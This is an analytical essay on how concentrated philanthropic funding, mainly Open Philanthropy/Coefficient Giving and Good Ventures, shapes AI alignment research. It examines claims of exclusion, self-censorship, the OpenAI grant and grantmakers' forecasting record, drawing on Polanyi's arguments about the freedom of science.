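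Wentworth says cancer research has survived something like this because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no equivalent test, since a method that seems to make today's models safe may provide very little evidence about a system much more capable than the researchers. Without such a test, nothing would stop the field's standards from drifting. He thinks private funders can choose useful work more often because they at least understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable.

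Several people in the discussion disagreed. One said that Wentworth was describing the effects of too much money on a difficult subject, and that private money on the same scale would have the same effects. This seems right, and it matters more now than it did in 2023 because Coefficient Giving's grants have grown so much. The same person doubted that private funders look very closely at the research, since in his experience most grantmakers in AI safety relied on superficial signs of quality. He also pointed to France, where permanent, publicly funded posts have supported a great deal of first-rate pure mathematics.

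Another commenter answered that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. That is a good reply to the French example, but it doesn't refute the main point, which is that public money can fund permanent posts instead of a flood of competitive grants. A permanent post lets a researcher ignore both the government and the typical colleague, which is what Wentworth would want for people with unusual ideas.

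A further objection was that machine learning is huge, receives a lot of public money and still makes progress, partly because experiments quickly show what works. Interpretability and other experimental parts of alignment might do equally well. Wentworth accepted that such work can provide useful foundations. But he thinks the dangers that could kill people are the ones with poor feedback, since people can usually fix a problem they can see coming. A field that rewards only what it can measure will drift away from those dangers.

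When asked to name a kind of research that public funding would have prevented, Wentworth called this the wrong question. He told a story about a farmer who ties a ribbon round a tree to mark where a leprechaun buried his gold, then returns to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest. Good research would still exist in a field full of bad research, but newcomers and funders would have trouble finding it. This is a different danger from Kitcher's. The field could contain more approaches than ever and still be narrow in practice, because nearly all the attention and new recruits would go to the same few.

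Like any researcher, Wentworth had some interest in the outcome. His own grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is small and makes its decisions fairly independently. But commenters estimated that between 40% and two-thirds of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so the private alternative he preferred also depended heavily on the dominant donor. His largest objection to public money was a separate one, that it would speed up AI development in general.

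Governments have since become substantial funders, which allows a rough test. Outsiders can trace about $97 million in funding for evaluations, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025. About $76 million of that came from public bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. The tally omits most of Open Philanthropy's evaluation grants, and adding them would lower the public share from 79% to about two-thirds. It also includes some institutes' whole budgets. Even so, governments and the largest private donor moved towards the same kind of work at about the same time. This would presumably not surprise Wentworth, since evaluations produce scores.

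Britain has taken a different approach. ARIA's programme on mathematical guarantees puts a large amount of public money into theory, and the Alignment Project also supports a wide range of subjects. ARIA gives individual programme directors a lot of freedom to choose unusual goals, so it is more like a wealthy donor with strong opinions than the system Wentworth feared. A theorist whom Coefficient Giving has turned down gains much more from ARIA than she would from another government institute focused on benchmarks.

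## Whether researchers who disagree with the funder are shut out

A funder may turn down a theorist because it thinks her proposal is weak or because it doesn't want to be associated with her, and the rejection will probably look the same either way. Polanyi accepted that scientists would sometimes turn away good unorthodox work, so a count of rejected dissenters would prove little unless it also recorded who turned them down and on what grounds.

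### Four meanings of suppression

People who say that a funder suppresses research can mean quite different things:

- a ban, which stops the work whoever is willing to pay for it;
- withdrawal, where a funder stops paying for work it used to support;
- refusal, where a funder never pays for the work at all;
- self-censorship, where researchers who hope for money drop a subject or hide a disagreement to improve their chances.

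No foundation can ban alignment research, but it can withdraw funding from researchers who disagree with it or refuse to fund them. Withdrawn funding is fairly easy to document because the people who lose it can say so. Refusals are harder to study because few people publish their rejections. Researchers may also censor themselves, which leaves no record and which outsiders cannot distinguish from agreement.

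Researchers can censor themselves without the funder doing anything. Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of a $500,000 grant and believes that publishing a criticism of the funder would cut that chance to 25%. By her estimate, publishing would cost her $25,000 in expected funding. She may well keep quiet even if the funder would have ignored or welcomed the criticism.

### The areas Good Ventures left

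In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of its giving in any one field. It said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision was its own rather than Open Philanthropy's. It told the affected grantees that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

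Good Ventures said that it was dropping work for reasons other than scientists' judgment of its quality, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. It presumably meant this kindly, but a follower of Polanyi would find it harder to accept than a decision to drop research because competent scientists think it poor.

A small share of a very large donor's budget can be most of the money in a small field. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong estimated that Good Ventures granted about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. Five per cent of that is $30 million, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all AI work in 2025.

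The announcement did not list the areas that Good Ventures was excluding. People who lost funding, or knew someone who had, worked out that they included the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could matter morally, as another example. None of these areas is technical alignment research.

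Dustin Moskovitz said in the online discussion that followed that attention, energy and political influence were scarcer than money, and that controversial grants used them up. He said he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust other people's judgement by default, including Open Philanthropy's. He also didn't want to discover that he had paid for a platform used by somebody he loathed. When people summed this up as worry about public relations, he objected that they were leaving out most of his reasons.

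These are ordinary reasons for a private person to stop funding something, and they have little to do with the quality of the research. Moskovitz did say that he had dropped areas in which he had little conviction. That is a kind of judgement of merit, but it was one donor's, and he did not claim that researchers in those areas shared it.

Good Ventures later changed its mind about some of this. In October 2025, Berger wrote that it was now open to supporting work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas. He did not think this was a huge change, because his organisation was by then working more with other donors. But more than fifteen months had passed, which is longer than many research grants last.

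### Habryka's accusation

Habryka made the most sweeping accusation, writing in 2024 that he could think of no one who had created or shaped the field of AI safety and could still get money from Open Philanthropy. He named thirteen people, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, and concluded that "the original geeks are being thoroughly ousted". He also thought the June announcement was misleading. In his account, besides leaving some subjects, Good Ventures had stopped funding anyone associated with certain ideas or communities, however good their other work was.

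Habryka then weakened the claim about founders, saying he meant they could not get money for the work they thought most important. He conceded that Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two researchers of similar standing, probably could get funding. One of the thirteen, Joe Carlsmith, was working at Open Philanthropy at the time. Habryka had also guessed, with considerable doubt, that Redwood Research would be refused funding, but Coefficient Giving now funds it. He has an interest here, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of his organisation's projects, and he thinks its grants as a whole do more harm than good.

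His claim about exclusion by association has better support. When Habryka told Moskovitz that the new policy looked more like a blacklist than a change of priorities, Moskovitz did not deny it. He had tried to make finer distinctions and failed, and he answered that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". Nobody has published the rule Good Ventures applied, so outsiders cannot tell how broad it was.

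Moskovitz also acknowledged a chilling effect, but only on Open Philanthropy's own staff. He said that a chill "wasn't what I was aiming for". He did not work in their office and accepted Habryka's account of how they felt, so his acknowledgment doesn't independently confirm that account.

In Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton's podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka argues that Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation. If he is right, the staff exclude more people than the donor would have done himself, because he never hears about the doubtful cases. The hosts admit that the episode is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send anyone and replied in writing.

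### What Open Philanthropy said in reply

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, replied to critics in late 2024 that a decision not to fund someone "says nothing about why we declined to fund them". He wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about his team's reasons were wrong. Often, he said, the team liked the work but had other priorities that quarter or thought another funder would suit it better.

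Muehlhauser is right about any single refusal, but a pattern of refusals can be more informative. When an organisation gives no reasons, applicants have to guess them. Some will guess that they offended somebody, and they will be more careful next time. Explaining refusals would take staff time and start arguments, but it would also correct the guesses that Muehlhauser complains about.

He also said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. This is good evidence that the funder doesn't demand agreement. It doesn't fully answer Habryka, whose complaint was mostly about people the donor found embarrassing or troublesome. A funder can support sceptics and still avoid people who share its views but have associations it finds embarrassing.

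Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre policy advocacy, but said the limits were far looser than Habryka had claimed. His team recommended such projects to other donors. He said that those donors turned down most of the recommendations but that the projects often found funding eventually.

Having several possible donors helps a project less if they share the same tastes. Suppose Open Philanthropy recommends a project to five donors, each of whom independently accepts one recommendation in five. The chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the donors all share the same tastes, it is closer to 20%. Habryka thought that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, which would leave little for projects Good Ventures rejected. Muehlhauser said this figure was wrong, especially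 for his own team.

The table sorts the main claims by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures left some areas for reasons other than the quality of the work | Its own announcement |
| It would not fund some right-of-centre policy advocacy | Muehlhauser's confirmation |
| It excluded people because of their associations | Habryka's account, which Moskovitz partly accepted |
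| Open Philanthropy's staff felt less free to act | Habryka's account, which Moskovitz took on trust |
| Founders of the field could not get money for their main work | Habryka's guesses, at least one of which later events contradicted |

The better-documented exclusions concern policy and community work. A donor who declines to pay for politics he dislikes is not suppressing science, and most people would find it strange to demand that he pay. But a donor who supplies most of a field's money owes people a clear statement of what he won't fund, so that they can look elsewhere before they give up a job. Moskovitz chose to say less because he expected critics to use every new detail against him. Judging by the length of the discussion, he was probably right, but saying less also left people to imagine a longer list of forbidden subjects than he may have had in mind.

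There is much less evidence about technical research. Nobody has shown that Good Ventures dropped a technical alignment agenda because it disliked the conclusions. A shortage of grantmakers could instead explain why there were so few technical grants in 2024. Still, community work and technical research overlap. Much alignment research appears first on LessWrong, so a donor who stops supporting the site affects the technical debate, even unintentionally.

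### Whether the work continued on other money

If one funder's refusal shuts researchers out, their work should shrink or stop afterward. The refusal is a nuisance and perhaps an injustice even when other donors step in, but the work continues.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is on Habryka's list of organisations that could not get Open Philanthropy's money. But large gifts in 2020 and 2021 let it go six years without a fundraiser, according to MIRI (2025), and MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves. Its December 2025 fundraiser aimed for $6 million. It raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and then Moskovitz gave $10 million.

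Moskovitz therefore supplied 61% of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised over those few months. This is very hard to reconcile with a lasting blacklist that includes MIRI. It also makes MIRI a weak example of an organization surviving on money from other funders. Without Moskovitz, it would have raised $6.3 million, enough for about ten months at its 2025 rate of spending.

The gift is weaker evidence about technical research, because MIRI now does less of it. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that in one year its research spending fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million, while its outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. MIRI had reserves and chose where to spend them, so lack of money does not explain the change.

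Habryka's own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, came closer to closing. It spent $3.1 million more than it earned in 2025, including a $1 million interest payment left over from 2024, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. It needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, its page on a donations website, shows $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum.

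Lightcone says that its former funders still think it cost-effective and stopped giving because of "political or institutional constraints". The claim comes from an appeal for donations, so some scepticism is reasonable, but it fits the reasons Good Ventures gave. One reader of the appeal wondered whether the community should plan for a replacement forum "that Coefficient is willing to fund". This sensible suggestion shows how a refusal can shape a field by leading people to design things that the funder will like, even when the rejected organisation survives.

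Digital minds research also continued, with gaps in funding. Eleos AI, which studies AI consciousness and welfare, started while Good Ventures was not funding the subject. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion, someone from the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that it had lost significant funding for this work. The organisation had raised some replacement funding but had no long-term commitments.

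The work mostly passes the test, but these are favourable cases. MIRI is about 25 years old and could call on 350 donors. Lightcone runs a website that nearly everyone in the field reads, and it still had to write an appeal of almost 15,000 words. A new researcher with an unfashionable idea has no such following, and if she gives up, there will be no later funding record to check.

Outsiders hear a biased sample of criticism because people criticise a funder most freely when they have savings, a permanent post or no funding left to lose. Habryka's long public attacks show that a critic can speak, but his main funder had already cut him off. A better measure would be to ask current grantees the same questions twice, once anonymously and once by name, and compare the answers.

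### Malaria research and the Gates Foundation

Malaria researchers had a similar argument in 2008. The Gates Foundation had put $1.2 billion into the field since 2000, and Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme, wrote in a memo to the organisation's director general that the money was doing some harm. The New York Times obtained the memo and reported on it that February.

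Kochi complained that the leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*. *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention*, a paper by critics of Gates-funded work on cancer screening, quotes his explanation that "each has a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others". He warned that the foundation's dominance could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) reports that he also feared it would weaken peer review and push the World Health Organization out of policymaking.

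The foundation replied that it was not holding any researchers captive and that it actively encouraged outside review. Kochi had not really accused it of holding anyone captive. He was describing scientists who protect one another's work because they share a funder, which they could do without any pressure from the foundation. The reply about outside review is more relevant, but such review works only if there are enough competent outsiders to do it.

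Suppose 70% of the qualified reviewers in a field depend on one donor, and an editor picks three of them at random. All three will depend on the donor 34% of the time, and at least two will 78% of the time. An editor who knows this can choose reviewers from elsewhere, but only if they understand the work. This matters for Polanyi's argument because he relied on scientists in neighbouring fields to judge each other's work, and he said little about what happens when one benefactor funds them all.

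Kochi's memo was one official's warning, not a study, and the World Health Organization quickly said it did not share his views as a whole. The later evidence about the foundation is mixed. David McCoy and colleagues published a critical analysis of its grants in 2009, and malaria researchers with large Gates awards disputed it in a letter to the Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. We would expect such a letter if Kochi's theory were right, but also if the researchers simply knew the grants well and thought McCoy had made mistakes. They pointed out, for instance, that he had not counted money the main recipients passed on to others.

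Self-censorship seems to be the more persistent problem. Undark's *The Gates Foundation's Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews* (2025) quotes the political scientist Jeremy Youde on the "Bill Chill", a reluctance among people who receive the foundation's money to criticise it. Undark also found several academics willing to criticise the foundation by name, including McCoy, although his institute and every university in the article had received at least one Gates grant. So this reluctance is far from universal, at least among people in universities.

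Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint approached 29 people who work on global health in Germany and interviewed 11 of them for *Private capital in a public field* (2026). Several who declined, especially in government and in the foundations themselves, feared being identified or harmed professionally if they took part. One interviewee imagined having to choose between accepting Gates money and telling twenty colleagues that they would lose their jobs: "You take the money and you swallow critique." The interviewee added that this was a sign of the whole sector's dependence and was not unique to Gates.

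Eleven interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest looking at organisations whose staff would lose their jobs if a single grant ended. Another interviewee thought an organisation could hardly call itself independent once one funder paid for more than half of its budget. Many alignment nonprofits have received well over half of their budget from one funder.

### Donors whose money comes from AI companies

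Much of the new money for AI safety will come from Anthropic shareholders, who have pledged many billions of dollars. Some people in the field expect these donors to avoid funding anyone who says the company should slow down or stop, even without coordinating. Employees share an office, friends and a financial interest, so their separate choices could have much the same effect as a policy. People who think the company should not exist are also unlikely to have taken a job there, so the group's views are less varied to begin with.

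Corporate funding of alignment research is usually compared to drug companies paying for research on their own products. The comparison fits an AI company's own grants quite well, but it fits its employees' private giving less well. A drug company can choose the researchers, see the results early and decide what to do with them, while an employee who gives $50,000 to a nonprofit can do none of this. Employees influence research almost entirely by choosing whom to support.

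The donors with the longest records have not shut out researchers who disagree with them. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, yet Moskovitz gave to MIRI and Tallinn is the main donor behind its matching money. MIRI is among the organisations most opposed to Anthropic's work, and its leaders wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Moskovitz and Tuna are a small sample, though, and neither is typical of the donors to come. Both worried about AI before Anthropic existed. Unlike an employee with most of her savings in the company's shares, neither has a manager there, and they no longer stood to gain personally from their stake once it was in a nonprofit.

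Some kinds of criticism of AI companies may also be safer for grantees than others. Muehlhauser wrote that several of Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly criticised the leading companies and that he wished it happened more often. Habryka's impression was that mixing praise with complaint did a grantee no harm, but that telling Anthropic to stop altogether was riskier. Both could be right, in which case donors would fund plenty of scrutiny of how a company tests its models but rather little argument about whether it should be building them.

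A handful of dissenting Anthropic employees could keep a critical organisation running. If Anthropic's employees gave $380 million a year to AI safety, as in the earlier example, 2% of it would be $7.6 million, almost exactly what MIRI spent in 2025. The organisation would still be tiny compared with the groups that the other 98% supported, and newcomers would encounter its arguments less often.

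That depends on the dissenting employees finding the critics. Most will rely on advisers, and an adviser who wants to keep a client has some reason to leave out an organisation that calls the client's employer dangerous. Muehlhauser has said that some organisations may prefer donors who don't have his own organisation's past or present ties to AI companies. With this in mind, an adviser could show every client a few groups that oppose the client's employer and the best case for funding them.

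## Whether a few funders can judge which research matters

Someone has to decide which research is worth showing to a donor. Polanyi thought no central body could make such decisions well, and he supported this view with two stories from the end of the Second World War.

### Relativity and the neglected subjects

In January 1945, on the BBC discussion programme the Brains Trust, someone asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity had. The theory was forty years old, and neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy at the expense of mass, as Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² requires. Polanyi admits that he and Russell might have done better, but he thinks Einstein could not possibly have foreseen the bomb when he started, because scientists had to make a dozen or more other major discoveries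 first.

The failure on the radio proves very little. Polanyi was a chemist and Russell a philosopher, and plenty of physicists in the secret American bomb programme could have answered the question that January. (They were also working on a problem their government had set them.)

Polanyi's point about Einstein is better, but it concerns a discovery that Einstein sought for its own sake. A planner in 1905 would have had to start with the theory and guess its uses, whereas an alignment funder starts with the use and looks for research that might serve it. That is easier when the research is only a step or two from the goal. If a funder has an 80% chance of being right about each step between a piece of research and its use, its chance of being right about the whole path is 64% for two steps and about 7% for twelve. Polanyi's example is therefore a fair warning to anyone ranking theories of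 agency, but a much weaker one to someone choosing between two tests for dangerous behaviour in today's models.

In the summer of 1945 Sir Charles Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, asked the Royal Society for help on behalf of the University Grants Committee, which advised the government on university funding. He feared that universities were filling posts according to fashion and leaving important subjects short of people. The society asked its specialist committees to list neglected subjects and planned to repeat the survey regularly.

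Polanyi thought the exercise was pointless, but he helped compile the chemistry list. He found the result "vague and trivial". Darwin himself called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". A year after the exercise began, the society wrote to the universities with seven recommendations for new research schools, including a strong school of analytical chemistry. Nobody at Manchester mentioned that recommendation to Polanyi, who was the professor of physical chemistry there.

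Polanyi concluded that the Royal Society had proved that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science. That is far too much to conclude from one episode, especially since he had opposed the exercise from the start. The committees also had no money to offer, so the universities' indifference shows that they ignored unfunded advice, not that the listed subjects were getting enough attention. Coefficient Giving's 2025 list of research areas came with about $40 million, and according to the organisation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the list helped to more than triple its technical safety grants in a year.

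The vagueness of the lists is harder to explain away, because some of the best scientists in Britain wrote them. Perhaps experts are better at judging other scientists than at identifying missing research. Polanyi wanted each university to appoint the most eminent person it could get, whatever their speciality. He pointed out that Manchester had given its physics chair in turn to Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett, each of whom worked in a "rare" branch of physics at the time. Four famous names picked in hindsight are also weak evidence, but a funder can at least follow Polanyi's rule.

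In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman made his name in number theory, so his eminence is a good reason to expect excellent mathematics from the institute but a weaker reason to expect that the mathematics will matter for alignment.

### The grant to OpenAI

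In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee work on safety and governance with one other director.

The case for the grant had roughly three steps. AI might transform the world within twenty years. If it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that only worked on reducing the risks. Working closely with OpenAI would therefore do more good than supporting any particular line of research. Few philanthropists were making claims like the first two in 2017, and both look very good in hindsight. People have argued about the third ever since.

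In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must instead have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. But at $10 million a year, the grant would have covered nearly a third of OpenAI's 2017 spending. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million.

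This calculation also supports a different group of critics, who think the grant sped up the technology it was meant to make safer. One defender of the grant, who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the money. He thought it would just have raised its next round sooner. Another participant was more worried about OpenAI's employees than about the money. He guessed that those with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though he didn't think most of them worked there because of the grant.

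Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than a company in its place probably would have. He seemed to count the grant among his organisation's better ones.

He had left OpenAI's board by then, because his wife had helped start Anthropic. In November 2023 the board, which still included a former Open Philanthropy analyst, fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The next day one commenter wrote that the grant still looked like a good bet. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. Opinions of a six-year-old grant changed with the news, which suggests nobody had a very good way to assess it.

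Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders can't answer this, because board meetings are private and people who know more say they are not free to talk. The grant may have been a good decision that turned out badly, a bad decision, or a success that those who know about it can't discuss.

Open Philanthropy identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable partners largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of these advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this but didn't name the advisers it had relied on. Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods of scientists are supposed to give a funder judgements from people with nothing to gain, and Amodei and Christiano were too close to OpenAI, the recipient,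 to provide that.

### Early successes and a late expansion

Coefficient Giving's more convincing successes began as small grants. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to students connected to a Stanford group on existential risk, who wanted to run a summer programme for people entering AI safety. The programme became MATS, which started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains several groups of around 100 people a year and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security.

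Another early grantee, Redwood Research, pioneered the study of AI control, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since taken up. Coefficient Giving also funded Cybench, a set of tests from Percy Liang's group at Stanford that evaluators now use to check models for dangerous hacking skills before release.

Coefficient Giving chose these examples itself, partly to attract other donors. Some of the evidence is also circular, because the funder helps to fund both MATS and the organisations where many MATS graduates take jobs. Cybench is a better example, because the companies and government institutes that use it don't need to please a foundation.

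These successes do not really show a central funder picking the right problems, though. Berger writes that many of the most important grantees did not look important at first. In its early years, Coefficient Giving mostly paid for training and new research centres, and it let grantees explore different approaches. Polanyi could reasonably claim these grants as evidence for his view.

The clearest mistake the funder admits is that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable (Berger, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, 2025). Berger puts its technical safety grants at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the 2025 amount was already right in 2024, the field missed out on about $111 million. That is an upper limit, because there may not have been enough good projects to use that much.

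Coefficient Giving says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was making grants independently at the time. But that fund gave only about $10 million in 2025, 9% of the $111 million. Other donors can correct a dominant funder's mistake only if they have enough money.

Polanyi's argument is about what a centre can know, but here the centre had the right belief and did too little about it. Its forecasts of AI progress are a better test of his argument. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Open Philanthropy expected powerful AI much too late, put the chance of disaster too low, and let these beliefs control its funding. His main example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, which gave a median estimate of 2050 for AI as consequential as the Industrial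 Revolution.

People who knew the organisation replied that most of its AI safety money had gone to work on scenarios in which AI arrived sooner and posed more risk than that, because staff thought they could do more about those scenarios. They also pointed out that Cotra's report had predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

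Berger now says that people with short timelines, who expect AI to outperform humans at most intellectual work within a few years, have been much more accurate than he was. So Yudkowsky seems right about the direction of the error. But a funder that had deferred to the best-known forecasters would have been even less accurate. This is a difficulty for Polanyi's argument, because consulting more widely would have made the centre's judgement worse.

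### How well the funder predicts its own grants

Open Philanthropy's staff often attach predictions to their grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) checked how these had turned out across every cause the organisation funded. Of 2,850 predictions, 1,345 had come due. Staff had scored 743 of these as true or false, marked 115 as not assessed and left 487 unscored.

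Prieto used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, though on different questions.

The score has three parts:

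Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty was about 0.25, because roughly half the predictions came true. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. The maximum here is 0.25, and Open Philanthropy scored 0.037. Calibration error was about 0.004, which is very good. The staff knew how uncertain they were, but they could not tell successes from failures very well. Someone could get the same resolution by sorting the predictions into two equal groups, where 69% of the predictions in one group and 31% in the other came true.

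Staff gave only eight events more than a 90% chance. Slightly more than half of them happened, but eight is too few to show much. The 487 unscored predictions are a bigger problem. If their average score were 0.30, the combined record would be no better than always saying 50%. There is no particular reason to think they were that bad, but the people who made the predictions usually scored them too.

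Prieto thinks the low resolution may come from haste, since staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. More careful forecasts might do better, but they would still mostly be about things like whether a grantee will hire enough analysts or whether the funder will want to renew the grant. The published example closest to a judgment of merit gives a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Only 13% of the predictions covered four or more years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that old forecasts covering ten years or more were often too vague to score.

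### Why mistakes are hard to see

Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of progress comparable to the malaria cases that a bed-net charity can count, because the systems they worry about most do not exist yet. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that AI safety has changed completely and now has plenty of concrete, useful work to do. Researchers can see whether a method catches a misbehaving model, but that doesn't resolve Wentworth's worry about systems much more capable than today's.

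Grantees could tell a funder about its mistakes, but they have obvious reasons not to. Yudkowsky suspects that they mostly tell it what it wants to hear.

Funders also rarely find out what happened to the proposals they rejected. Suppose a funder receives 400 proposals, supports 100 and sees 30 succeed. If 30 of the 300 rejected projects would also have succeeded, the funder's success rate was twice what drawing lots would have produced on average. If 90 would have succeeded, drawing lots would have done just as well. The funder's published record would look the same in both cases. Funders could follow rejected projects that found money elsewhere at very little cost, but funding a few borderline proposals at random and comparing them with those the staff preferred would be a better test.

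### Green-Lowe's case for written criteria

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws until it ran out of money in 2025, after five major funders had turned it down. He complains that the staff of these funders have almost no experience of grantmaking at traditional foundations, and that the lack of feedback prevents them from learning by trial and error. He also says they use no formal system for scoring grants, and that written criteria would show whether their decisions follow from their principles.

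Green-Lowe had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and applicants saw the results.

By contrast, when Open Philanthropy rejected his organisation, it praised the organisation's thinking, doubted its political skills and mentioned an "especially high bar", but gave no score or benchmark. It has published criteria for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but applies them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund does score proposals from −5 to +5, though each score is one person's overall impression. When Green-Lowe asked one of its managers about formal criteria, the manager replied that no functional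 fund in the world had them. Green-Lowe gives several examples that show this is false.

He has an obvious interest here, and his complaint concerns policy work, where staff with research backgrounds may well undervalue lobbying. It is harder to apply to technical research, because two parts of his argument conflict. If nobody gets enough feedback to learn which grants worked, there is no way to know what the criteria should reward. Homelessness officials could give points for apartments because they already knew homeless people needed them. A technical funder that gave points for papers would get more of the "masses of useless papers" Bernal complained about.

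The table shows how much can depend on the weights. Two imaginary proposals have scores out of ten on three criteria.

| Proposal | Track record | Measurable output | Originality | Total if weights are 40%, 40%, 20% | Total if weights are 20%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 8 | 9 | 3 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| New theory | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Somebody still has to choose the weights, and that choice decides which proposal wins, but applicants could see the choice and argue with it. Green-Lowe would let funders overrule the totals as long as they write down a reason each time, which would also leave a record to check later. He estimates that a large funder could do this for about half a percent of what it gives away. His proposal seems better than unexplained judgement or rigid rules, because it keeps the grantmaker's discretion and only asks for an explanation.

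### Judgement that cannot be written down

Polanyi's work offers a defense of the grantmakers. He argued that nobody can fully state the methods of scientific inquiry, so scientists have to pass them on as craftsmen do, from master to apprentice. An experienced chemist may see that a proposal is hopeless before she can explain why. If funders accepted only reasons she could write down, they would lose some of what she knows. In 2017, Open Philanthropy similarly wrote that its full thinking on the size of its OpenAI grant would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate".

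But Polanyi gives this licence only to people who practise the craft. He wrote that discovery comes only to "a mind immersed in its pursuit", and he wanted scientists to control one another's work because outsiders lack this skill. A grantmaker can therefore claim the licence only for the kinds of alignment research they have done, and only for a while after they stop. By Green-Lowe's account, a typical grantmaker spent a couple of years on AI safety research before moving into other roles, which is a short apprenticeship in a field that changes so quickly.

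Grantmakers may have a different skill, which comes from seeing hundreds of proposals and learning which people finish what they start. This skill is useful, and a specialist who reads only her own field's papers may lack it. But it helps funders judge people and plans, not which assumptions about advanced AI are true, and Prieto's results suggest that even the skill at judging plans was fairly modest.

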